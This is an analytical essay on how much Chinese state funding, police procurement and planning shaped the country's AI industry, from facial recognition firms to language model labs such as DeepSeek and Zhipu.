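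Cheng and colleagues offer stronger evidence of cause, because the change in budget law affected some cities more than others for reasons unrelated to later outcomes. In the cities it pushed furthest from subsidies towards equity, fewer firms entered, but the new ones were better capitalised. Patents, citations and private venture investment all rose. The comparison covers all industries, so it is better evidence about equity as a policy tool than about AI.

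Cheng and colleagues find that state funds prefer more mature companies with larger registered capital, while Beraja and colleagues find that these funds pick AI firms with weaker records. Both findings could be true, since a well-capitalised company may have produced little software.

Neither study shows whether the money was well spent. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justified the investment or exceeded what other policies would have achieved. But equity seems to have done better than the subsidies it replaced, and the state funds probably found some firms that private investors had missed.

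### Idle computers and a shortage of chips

The clearest waste is in data centres. In October 2024, an HSBC analyst said in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) that some government-backed centres sat idle because they were too small or too far from the big cities. According to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, China had announced more than 500 projects and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024, and up to 80% of the new capacity was unused, according to Chinese reports. Centres in the west had cheap electricity but were too distant for services that need a quick response.

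China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to official data reported in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). Customers used only 36.8% of the computing time on offer in 2025. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur put average use at about 30%.

Meanwhile, large AI companies were short of chips. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers were idle, and Chinese firms were paying for computing in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. 赛格大道 attributes the mismatch to officials and companies measuring success differently. Companies that train models care about how many hours of computing they can get on good chips, and at what price. Local governments judge a centre by the investment it brings, its number of racks and its theoretical computing power, so a centre can meet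 all of a county's measures even if no AI company wants to rent it.

The averages hide some successes. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a location near Beijing, has attracted large technology companies, and its operating and planned capacity reached about 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls it a lazy assumption that China's data centres are empty. It counts more than 1,000 facilities one by one and puts national capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. This shows that much of the building is real, but not that the small government centres are busy.

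In Guizhou, a poor south-western province that invested early in data centres, building continues despite high local debt, and researchers see limited economic gains for residents, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026).

### Is the waste worth it?

Xi Jinping himself has complained about the duplication, even though local officials' superiors had spent eight years telling them that AI was a priority. At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, he said that new projects always seemed to be in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) took the question from the front page of the People's Daily, the party newspaper.

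Wang argues that the waste is justified because the system is very good at building industries, even though it earns poor returns for investors. In electric vehicles, about 500 companies appeared between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies, and some 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to build cars cheaply enough to win customers abroad, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang sees the same pattern starting in AI. At least 130 Chinese language models existed by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive called the contest a waste of computing power. But competition cut the price of using models by more than 90%, and use rose sharply.

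The argument is strongest on adoption, since cheap models do spread, but weaker on what the state contributed. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all took part in the price war and could have paid for it without a guidance fund. The comparison with cars also fits some kinds of spending better than others. A failed car maker leaves behind trained engineers and suppliers whom its rivals can use, and a failed model company may do the same. An idle data centre gives few people useful experience, and its chips lose value as better ones arrive. So a defender of overinvestment can reasonably accept many failed start-ups and still object to idle data centres.

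The provincial promises are harder to defend because China's AI firms are concentrated in a few cities. The estimate that Ding cites puts 43% of them in Beijing, 15% in Shanghai and 12% in Shenzhen, or more than 70% in total. Researchers and investors benefit from being near each other, which puts a fund in a distant province at a disadvantage. Local action can still work where there are existing strengths to build on, as in Hefei with speech recognition. Lin G. (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, defends the spread of local experiments as China's own way of developing AI, unlike the central management that produced its high-speed railways. But experiments are useful when they differ, and the provinces have mostly tried the same things.

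The provincial plans for 2026–2030 suggest that Xi's question had a limited effect. All 31 outlines cover AI, and they use the term more than 1,400 times in total, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). Twenty-three provinces plan to improve their computing infrastructure, and nine support general-purpose large models. An official at the national planning agency told provinces to avoid "blind expansion" and choose priorities that suit local conditions. Some have chosen such priorities, including Ningxia, which is collecting data on its wine industry.

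Cities appear to be more selective. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI as an industry to develop in their new plans, according to a count cited by 赛格大道. The most popular choice is now the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft, which 257 cities have picked.

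## Did Chinese state demand build a surveillance industry?

Chinese governments also bought AI, and police forces were among the biggest buyers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, matched 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms to government purchasing records for 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security agencies.

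These purchases helped the industry grow, and Chinese face recognition became as good as any in the world. The 2017 plan contributed little to this because the police were already buying the technology. The firms' expertise in face recognition was also a poor starting point for building language models.

### How a police contract can help a shop

Suppose a police force hires a firm to supply software that finds suspects on its street cameras. The firm gets access to the police's video, and perhaps to labelled images that link faces to names, and uses this data to train an algorithm, for example to follow one person from camera to camera. It can then adapt the algorithm for a retail chain that wants to track shoppers. The amount of data can be very large. In August 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

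A contract could also hurt the firm's commercial work, since engineers who are busy with the police have less time for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman set out both possibilities in a small model. Let q be the firm's output of commercial software, d the government data it can use, p its private data, s the inputs it can share between customers (such as tools for managing large datasets) and n the inputs it can't share (such as engineers' time). Extra government data then changes commercial output by

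Δq/Δd = ∂q/∂d + (∂q/∂p)(Δp/Δd) + (∂q/∂s)(Δs/Δd) + (∂q/∂n)(Δn/Δd)

The direct benefit of the data, ∂q/∂d, is positive, and better data tools add to it. If the firm moves engineers to police work, n falls and the last term is negative. The total could be positive, zero or negative, so its sign has to be determined from evidence.

### What the police data added

Firms that win police contracts differ from firms that don't, and a contract brings money, reputation and political contacts as well as data. The researchers therefore compared police contracts with each other. They called a contract data-rich if governments in the prefecture (a large city and its surroundings) had bought more than the median number of surveillance cameras per resident. They then measured how each firm's software releases changed after its first police contract, and whether the change was bigger if that contract was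 data-rich.

Three years after a data-poor contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than they otherwise would have, by the study's estimates. After a data-rich contract the figure was about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, and it equals 20% of what the firms had produced before. Data-rich contracts also added 2.9 products for government customers, which the paper gives as a 52% increase. (Measured against the average of 7.8 government products in the paper's own summary statistics, it would be 37%.)

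The two groups of firms had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts, which supports a causal reading. The result also held without contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and without contracts between firms and governments in their home provinces. Firms also seem to have wanted the data, since more of them bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower prices.

The study's outcome measure is weaker than its design. The researchers counted entries in the industry ministry's software register and used a neural network to sort them by intended customer. The network's median accuracy in validation was 72%, so some of the "commercial" products may have been for governments. The estimates barely changed when the researchers kept only the classifications the network was most confident about. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a set of conference comments on the study,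 Bombardini (2021) called the study and a companion paper the first to show important spillovers from government purchases of AI software to commercial AI.

In the sample, 387 firms had a data-rich first contract. At 1.9 products each, the extra data produced roughly 700 commercial products over three years. The approximately 6,000 firms that never won a government contract released an average of 6.3 commercial products, or about 38,000 in total. Product counts understate the effect of the data if the largest firms won the contracts, as they probably did. Even so, the extra data seems to have had a real but fairly small effect on the industry's output.

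### Protest, purchases and suppliers

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether police bought face recognition to control protest, whether it worked, and how the purchases affected the suppliers. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events in the news, and linked them to purchases by local police.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because a growing city might have both more protests and more police spending, a second estimate used only differences in unrest linked to the weather. Conditions such as thunder affect whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China, and they have no obvious link to police budgets. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Police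 also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new hires had desk jobs.

One standard deviation of unrest, however, is about 18 events in a quarter, when the average prefecture had 2.4. Those 18 events were associated with about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. If the relationship is linear, the average level of unrest explains only about 5% of police purchases, or 10% using the weather-based estimate. These estimates suggest that police bought most of their face recognition for other reasons.

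To test whether the technology suppressed protest, the researchers measured how strongly protest responded to weather that usually encourages it. They could not simply compare places with more and less of the technology, because places with more unrest buy more of it. In prefectures where police had one standard deviation more face recognition contracts, the response was a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more cameras, the response was about half as large. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference, which suggests that good local administration does not explain the result. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the test it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

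To measure the effect on suppliers, Beraja and colleagues studied police contracts signed after a quarter of above-median unrest. Within two years, firms that won their first such contract had released about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Around five of these were commercial. The researchers then compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police agency in places with as much unrest. The advantage of the police contract was 9.8 products, but it fell to 4.0 and lost statistical significance when they controlled for firm size and contract value. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, because the money is one way a contract helps.

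Police contracts signed in places without unrest boosted suppliers' commercial software development about as much as those signed after unrest. Suppliers therefore benefited from police demand in general, and a contract's political motive made little difference.

Popular accounts of "AI-tocracy" tend to leave out the paper's limits. The paper does not claim that Chinese AI innovation is mainly rooted in repression, and it describes the new products as small inventions. Because it covers only facial recognition firms, it could not show whether police demand drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI.

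### Selling abroad

Police contracts also seem to have helped firms export. Firms that won one after unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts. This is a large increase from a very small base, since only about 1% of the winners exported between 2014 and 2021.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the hundred largest economies, Chinese firms sold to 83 countries and American firms to 57. The paper attributes China's lead partly to the "home-market effect", the idea that a country with strong domestic demand for a product gets good at making it and then exports it. In China, much of that demand came from the state.

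Chinese firms were about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, after controlling for China's exports of other advanced technologies. American exports did not show this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest.

The data on deals come from company announcements and news reports, and prices are known for only about 5% of the deals. China had the largest share of deals, at 15%, but did not dominate the market.

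### Was this frontier capability?

Chinese developers ranked first in US government tests of face recognition in 2017 and 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests developers' sealed software on photographs they have not seen. In September 2017 Yitu, a Shanghai start-up, came first in four categories, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test*. In November 2018 Chinese entries took the top five places. China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018) lists them in order as two from Yitu, two from SenseTime and one from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), which belongs to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yitu, SenseTime and their rival Megvii all competed for the first time in that round, according to EqualOcean's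 *Yitu Won the Global Facial Recognition Competition for the Third Time, Consecutively*.

That ranking appears to cover one-to-one matching, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The results were closer for searching a large database for a face. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested 127 algorithms that developers submitted in February and June 2018. Microsoft's algorithm was the best at producing a list of candidates for a human investigator to check. With 1.6 million people in the database, it failed to put the right person first in 0.23% of searches.

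The order changed when NIST allowed only one false alarm per thousand searches for people who were not in the database. With 1.6 million people enrolled, Yitu had the lowest miss rate, at 1.6%. With 12 million, the miss rates were 10.7% for SIAT, 12.4% for Yitu and 15.8% for Microsoft. Grother and colleagues mention video surveillance as a use that needs such a limit, because cameras generate far more searches than people can review. The Chinese entries were strongest at the task that matters most for police cameras, which fits the argument about state demand but doesn't prove it.

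The lead in database search did not last long. The next round tested algorithms submitted in late 2018, and Microsoft and the Japanese company NEC were the most accurate at producing candidate lists, according to NIST (2019). NIST stressed that its reports are only a snapshot. Chinese firms stayed near the top of other rankings. *AI-tocracy* ranks them in the first four places for prediction accuracy, and a later article, *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, lists SenseTime among the top-scoring vendors. More recently still, Megvii was near the top of a one-to-one ranking, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report*.

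Some companies that sell face recognition never entered the tests, so the top-ranked firm was not necessarily the best in the world. But the best Chinese firms were clearly at the frontier of face recognition by 2018.

### The cameras came before the plan

Yitu won its four first places two months after the State Council published the 2017 plan, so the firm must have built most of that capability before the plan. The State Council had also already claimed in the plan that China led in visual recognition.

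The police programmes were older still. The procurement study includes contracts for three national surveillance projects: Skynet, Peaceful City and Bright Transparency (better known in English as Sharp Eyes). The police began Skynet in the mid-2000s. In May 2015, nine central agencies told local governments to build a networked video system covering key public places by 2020. The study's series for government purchases start in 2014, at 1,899 face recognition contracts and 755,134 cameras.

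The state created demand for face recognition by setting a target for cameras, two years before the AI plan. The plan may have sped things up, but the procurement study can't show whether it did. Its method removes the effect of anything that influenced all the firms at the same time, and the study gives government policies promoting AI as an example.

### The platforms chose firms that were already ahead

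The central government's most visible support for particular companies under the plan was the title "national AI open innovation platform", which the Ministry of Science and Technology began awarding in November 2017. Each title went to a leading company, which would take charge of one application and open its tools to smaller firms and researchers. By August 2019 there were fifteen platforms.

| Named | Company and application |
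|---|---|
| 2017 | Baidu (automated driving), Alibaba Cloud (city management), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (speech) |
| 2018 | SenseTime (computer vision) |
| 2019 | Yitu (visual computing), Megvii (image perception), Hikvision (video perception), Huawei (basic software and hardware), Ping An (finance), JD.com (supply chains), Xiaomi (smart homes), Qihoo 360 (security), TAL (education), MiningLamp (marketing) |

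Four of the fifteen work mainly on images or video, and none of the applications is a general-purpose language model. The industry ministry's December 2017 product list, which set numerical goals for face recognition, also did not include one.

The title probably helped companies win customers and investors, because local officials could see from it which companies Beijing approved of. But Yitu had led NIST's rankings for almost two years before the science ministry named it. The ministry was recognising companies that were already strong, so its choices are poor evidence that it created them.

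### The case for commercial demand

Three facts from the procurement research suggest that private customers were the main cause of the industry's growth. Only 14% of the facial recognition firms won any government contract. Those that did had already released an average of 9.0 commercial products, against 7.3 for governments. Firms that never won a contract also made more commercial software than government software.

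The technology did not come from police data either. Grother and colleagues attribute the large gains in accuracy between 2013 and 2018 to deep convolutional neural networks, a type of image-processing model described in published research. At least 28 developers, many of them without access to Chinese police video, beat the best algorithm of 2013. One of the most influential designs, ResNet, came from Microsoft's Beijing research lab in 2015, and its co-author Jian Sun became Megvii's chief scientist the next year. The firms also had plenty of work in China's consumer market. Phone makers wanted face unlocking, banks wanted remote identity checks, and Megvii supplied face recognition for the payment app Alipay.

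Sales figures suggest the opposite for the largest firms. Megvii reported in its 2019 application to list in Hong Kong that 73% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from its city business, which sold camera systems for public places and buildings. City customers accounted for 46% of SenseTime's revenue in 2021. Many of these customers, but not all, were governments.

Private demand and public research probably explain why China had so many face recognition firms and why the technology worked. Police and city contracts then turned a few of those firms into large companies, gave them unusually good data and set the direction of their work. Without state demand, China would still have had a face recognition industry, but it would have been smaller and focused more on phones and less on street cameras.

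### What became of the four firms

The best-known Chinese computer-vision companies were SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, which the press called the "four AI dragons". Their dependence on the police exposed them to US restrictions. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, citing the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It added CloudWalk in 2020. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in all four. The firms continued their technical work under the export restrictions, and NIST was testing a new SenseTime algorithm in early 2021 (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021).

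| Firm | Losses the firm reported | Stock market |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 | Listed in Hong Kong, December 2021 |
| Megvii | 5.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2019 | Withdrew its Shanghai application in 2024 |
| Yitu | More than 7 billion yuan from 2017 to mid-2020 | Withdrew its Shanghai application in 2021 |
| CloudWalk | 0.7 billion yuan in 2024 | Listed in Shanghai, May 2022 |

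The firms' early losses look worse than they were because accounting rules made the firms book a loss whenever their investors' preferred shares rose in value. The later losses came from weak business. City governments ran short of money, and each wanted a system built to its own specifications, so a firm could not sell the same product many times. CloudWalk's revenue fell from about 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 0.4 billion in 2024. SenseTime's city business shrank to less than a tenth of its revenue by 2023.

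Skill in facial recognition mostly didn't carry over to language models, and the mechanism in the procurement study suggests why. Police video helps a firm sell to shops because both police and shops want software that recognises people on camera. That video is almost useless for teaching a model to write or program, which takes enormous amounts of text and far more computing power. A firm's collection of faces, its most distinctive asset, therefore lost much of its value when the frontier of AI moved to language.

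Money, computers and engineers transfer more easily. SenseTime opened a large computing centre in Shanghai in 2022 and released its own language model in April 2023. Generative AI brought in 77% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, though that category includes renting out computing power. SenseTime is the only one of the four to have moved into generative AI on a large scale. CloudWalk also released a language model in 2023, but its revenue fell sharply the next year. The Chinese models closest to the American frontier have come from other companies, a few of them founded by former SenseTime employees.

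## Where did China's leading language model labs come from?

Private money paid for most of China's leading language model labs. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, while Alibaba and ByteDance funded their Qwen and Doubao models from their own profits. Venture capitalists and internet companies backed Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, took much state money before its models came close to the American ones. State laboratories built very large models as early as 2021, but companies soon overtook them. The laboratories' main contribution was probably the people who worked there.

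The table applies the tests of timing and money to six developers. The model dates are rough judgements because there is no agreed threshold for calling a model near the frontier.

| Developer | Founded | Founders or leaders came from | First money | First model near the frontier | First known state stake | Public-sector customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | High-Flyer | V3 and R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | June 2026 | Not disclosed |
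| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Tsinghua University | Early-stage technology investors | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | By 2023 | 43% of its largest business line |
| MiniMax | 2022 | SenseTime | A game studio and venture capital | M2, October 2025 | None prominent | Few; mostly consumers |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Start-ups and American AI labs | Venture capital, then Alibaba | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Reported for January 2026 | Not disclosed |
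| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1999; Qwen 2023 | Microsoft, among others | Alibaba's profits | Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 2012, in the parent company | Not disclosed |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 2012; Doubao 2023 | Microsoft and Google, among others | ByteDance's profits | Doubao 1.5 Pro, January 2025 | 2021, 1% of a subsidiary | Not disclosed |

### DeepSeek before the state arrived

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade Chinese shares. By 2021 High-Flyer had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a year before the US government restricted their export to China. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money, and for three years he turned away outside investors.

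DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. The state fund that eventually bought a stake in the company, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, won approval only on January 17, 2025, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. State equity therefore can't have paid for the two models that made DeepSeek famous.

DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money.

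### Which state fund bought in?

Press reports disagree about which state fund backed DeepSeek's funding round. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund") was in talks to lead the round. The Next Web ran the headline *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, and Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote that the money came from the Chinese government. In June, The Information instead named the national AI fund.

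China's company register shows that the AI fund, not the Big Fund, invested in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's operating company registered two new shareholders in July, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The AI fund held about 0.28%, and a partnership for the other investors held 8.52%.

The reports about the Big Fund had some basis, because a small amount of the chip fund's money reached DeepSeek through the AI fund. The AI fund has 60.06 billion yuan, and zhangxinyue (2025) reports that 60 billion of it came from the third phase of the Big Fund, its only limited partner (an investor who supplies money but doesn't manage it).

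The published figures also fit together well enough to show how small. A luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, had to tell its shareholders about its indirect investment in DeepSeek. Its filing shows a fund paying 2.90 billion yuan for 0.8265%, which Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, converts to a value of 351 billion yuan for the whole company. At that price:

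- The AI fund's 0.28% cost about 1 billion yuan, the same amount that EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* gives.
- All the outside investors together, with 8.8%, paid about 31 billion yuan.
- Liang's 20 billion brings the total to 51 billion.

So the state fund supplied about 2% of the round. (Liang's money doesn't appear among the new shares in July. He may have paid it in earlier, since Liu, in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, reports that his direct holding rose from 1% to 34% in April.)

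The state's AI fund got much better terms than its size would suggest. The other outside investors, including Tencent, which put in ten times as much, had to join a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The AI fund bought its shares directly, kept its votes and can sell when it likes, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Its 0.28% vote can't overrule Liang, but the stake makes the state a shareholder of record in a company that Beijing cares about. Both sides may have wanted this, since Liang clearly didn't need the fund's 1 billion yuan.

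### The second round

State investors took a larger part a few months later. DeepSeek began talks on a second round within weeks, then paused them in July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang was annoyed that his remarks to investors had leaked. Before the pause, DeepSeek had aimed to raise at least 10 billion yuan. It eventually raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

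The register names 31 new investors in this round's partnership, which owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership. Among the state-linked investors, China Mobile has 7.65%, China Telecom 2.87% and a fund linked to the state insurer China Life 4.78%, or 15.3% together. Two investment banks with state owners, CITIC Securities and China International Capital Corporation, bring the state-linked total to about 25%.

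State-linked investors therefore put in 16 to 26 billion yuan for 2.6% to 4.3% of DeepSeek, depending on how "state-linked" is defined. These figures exclude state money inside private funds. For instance, several state banks own a very small share of DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

DeepSeek had the stronger bargaining position in these negotiations. It vetted the investors behind each fund and rejected at least one that several fund managers wanted to include. People who asked for better terms were mostly told there was nothing to discuss. At least one state investor dropped out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through the partnership. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnership, so the new shareholders have little say over what he builds.

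State investors bought into DeepSeek at a high price after it had succeeded, alongside many private investors who wanted more shares than they could get. The government therefore does not appear to have created the lab. The investment may help DeepSeek build later models, since the company says it will spend the money on research and computing. But the state-linked share is small, and private investors would almost certainly have bought it otherwise.

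### Zhipu, the closest thing to a state project

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory at Tsinghua, a state university in Beijing where its co-founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor (Lv, 2026, *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*). Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds invested in the company, and by 2023 its investors included a fund that manages national social-security money.

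Local governments then competed for Zhipu. In 2025 investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai announced stakes worth about 2.8 billion yuan in total, around a third of the roughly 8.4 billion yuan Zhipu raised before it went public. Most of these announcements came before GLM-4.5 in July 2025, so state money meets the timing test here. Zhipu also needed the money at the time, because it lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. At that rate, 2.8 billion yuan would have covered about seven months of losses.

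Zhipu also sells to the state. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* examines the prospectuses that the two companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, which public bodies prefer for privacy reasons. In the first nine months of 2025, 13.6% of this revenue came from telecommunications, where state-owned companies dominate, and 29.4% from other public-sector clients.

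Zhipu did not publish the public sector's share of its total revenue. But on-premise work made up about 85% of sales in the first half of 2025, so the public sector's 43% share of that work would be about 36% of total sales, or 70 million yuan. That is equal to less than 3% of Zhipu's losses. Police and city contracts could support a firm like Megvii, but investors paid for Zhipu's research, and no government contract came close to covering it.

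It is not clear that Chinese public bodies were choosing the best models. In 2024 the biggest seller of large language models in China was iFlytek, a partly state-owned speech company, with 9.4% of the market. Zhipu had 6.6%, Alibaba 6.4% and SenseTime 6.1%. ChinaTalk attributes iFlytek's lead to its large base of existing users. A firm with existing contacts in schools and hospitals can sell them a lot of software even if it is mediocre.

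Zhipu has also started selling public platforms in Southeast Asia, a business similar to the face recognition firms' exports. Sales are still tiny, at almost 18 million yuan from Malaysia and Singapore in nine months.

Of the six developers, Zhipu is the one where local government funds most plausibly changed the outcome. Private money was scarcer in early 2025 than it was by the time Zhipu listed, and without state funding the company might have had to shrink its research or sell itself to one of its larger shareholders. Its listing raised more than HK$4.3 billion ($552 million), and Hong Kong investors asked for over a thousand times the shares on offer. The company's market value rose from $7.4 billion on the first day to $95 billion by June 2026.

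### MiniMax and Moonshot

MiniMax is the best example of an indirect route from police demand to language models. Its founder, Yan Junjie, was a vice-president of SenseTime and the chief technology officer of its Smart City business, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). He left to found MiniMax in early 2022, having gained part of his management experience in an industry that city governments had paid for. MiniMax makes chatbots, video generators and a companion app, Talkie, in which users talk to invented characters.

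MiniMax's backers were mostly private, and Caproasia (2025) lists the game studio miHoYo, Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms Hillhouse, HongShan and IDG Capital among them. MiniMax and Zhipu both disclosed their yearly government grants before listing. ChinaTalk concludes that MiniMax sought less government money than Zhipu, which it calls "a state-fund darling". The largest dollar investor in MiniMax's listing, with $65 million, belonged to the government of Abu Dhabi.

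The customers were private too. MiniMax had more than 212 million users in over 200 countries and regions in the first nine months of 2025, and Talkie was its biggest earner. Revenue was nonetheless far too small to pay for the models. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |
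| Loss before tax | 73.7 | 269.2 | 465.2 | 1,871.6 |

Part of the 2025 loss probably comes from the accounting rule on preferred shares that also inflated the vision firms' early losses. Even so, private shareholders funded a company with almost no income for two years, which is what guidance funds are meant to do where private investors won't.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. He had studied at Tsinghua under Tang Jie, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, worked at the AI labs of Google and Facebook, and helped start another company. In the following financial year, Alibaba spent about $800 million on a stake of roughly 36% in Moonshot. By June 2026, investors valued the company at $30 billion.

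Lazarus counts Moonshot's $700 million round of January 2026 among those funded by state-backed capital. Her column is weak evidence for this because it names no state investor in the round and repeats the story about the Big Fund leading the DeepSeek round. Even if she is right, the round came six months after Moonshot released Kimi K2.

The Chinese government has also restricted Moonshot's access to American capital. In April 2026 its top planning agency told the developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American money without clearance. The US government had already barred American investors from Chinese AI companies in January 2025. With foreign money largely gone, Chinese start-ups have to rely more on domestic internet companies and the state. Some of the growth in state investment may simply be replacing foreign money that the two governments' restrictions kept out.

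### Alibaba and ByteDance

The companies with the largest budgets could fund AI without outside investors. Alibaba opened a research institute, the DAMO Academy, in October 2017 and promised to spend $15 billion on research over three years. Its researchers were training very large models by 2021, and its cloud division launched Qwen in April 2023. ByteDance started an AI lab in 2016 to improve the recommendations in its news and video apps, and released its Doubao chatbot in August 2023.

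Alibaba and ByteDance both have state shareholders, but that alone doesn't show that the state created their AI labs. China's sovereign wealth fund bought Alibaba shares in 2012, five years before the AI plan. In 2021 a state-backed entity took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat. Officials wanted influence over what the company's apps show the public, and the stake was far too small to finance a laboratory.

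In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. The national AI fund, the central government's dedicated AI investor, has 60 billion yuan for thirteen years, or less than 5 billion a year. Alibaba thus plans to spend more than 25 times as much each year as the fund. Not all of Alibaba's money goes to Qwen, because its cloud division rents much of its capacity to customers, but the fund also spreads its money across chips, data and applications.

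Internet companies also financed their own competitors. Tencent has stakes in DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, and Alibaba has stakes in all of them except DeepSeek. No government fund holds stakes of comparable size in as many of these labs. Internet companies probably did more than any other kind of investor to make the Chinese industry possible.

### The laboratories that the state founded

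Officials set up their own research institutes, which produced some of China's first very large models. The best known is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit that opened in November 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. Its members included Tsinghua, Peking University and several companies. Tang Jie led its main project, Wu Dao, while also building Zhipu.

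BAAI released Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage because it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the network for any given piece of text, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its parameters every time. BAAI also announced that Wu Dao had matched or beaten the best published results on nine benchmarks, including tests of filling in missing words and matching images to captions. These were real achievements, but Wu Dao was a family of models for different tasks, and the results didn't make it a better general-purpose system than GPT-3.

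Wu Dao never became a widely used product. Version 3.0, which BAAI announced in June 2023, was a set of much smaller open models. By then ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and Alibaba and Baidu had launched chatbots.

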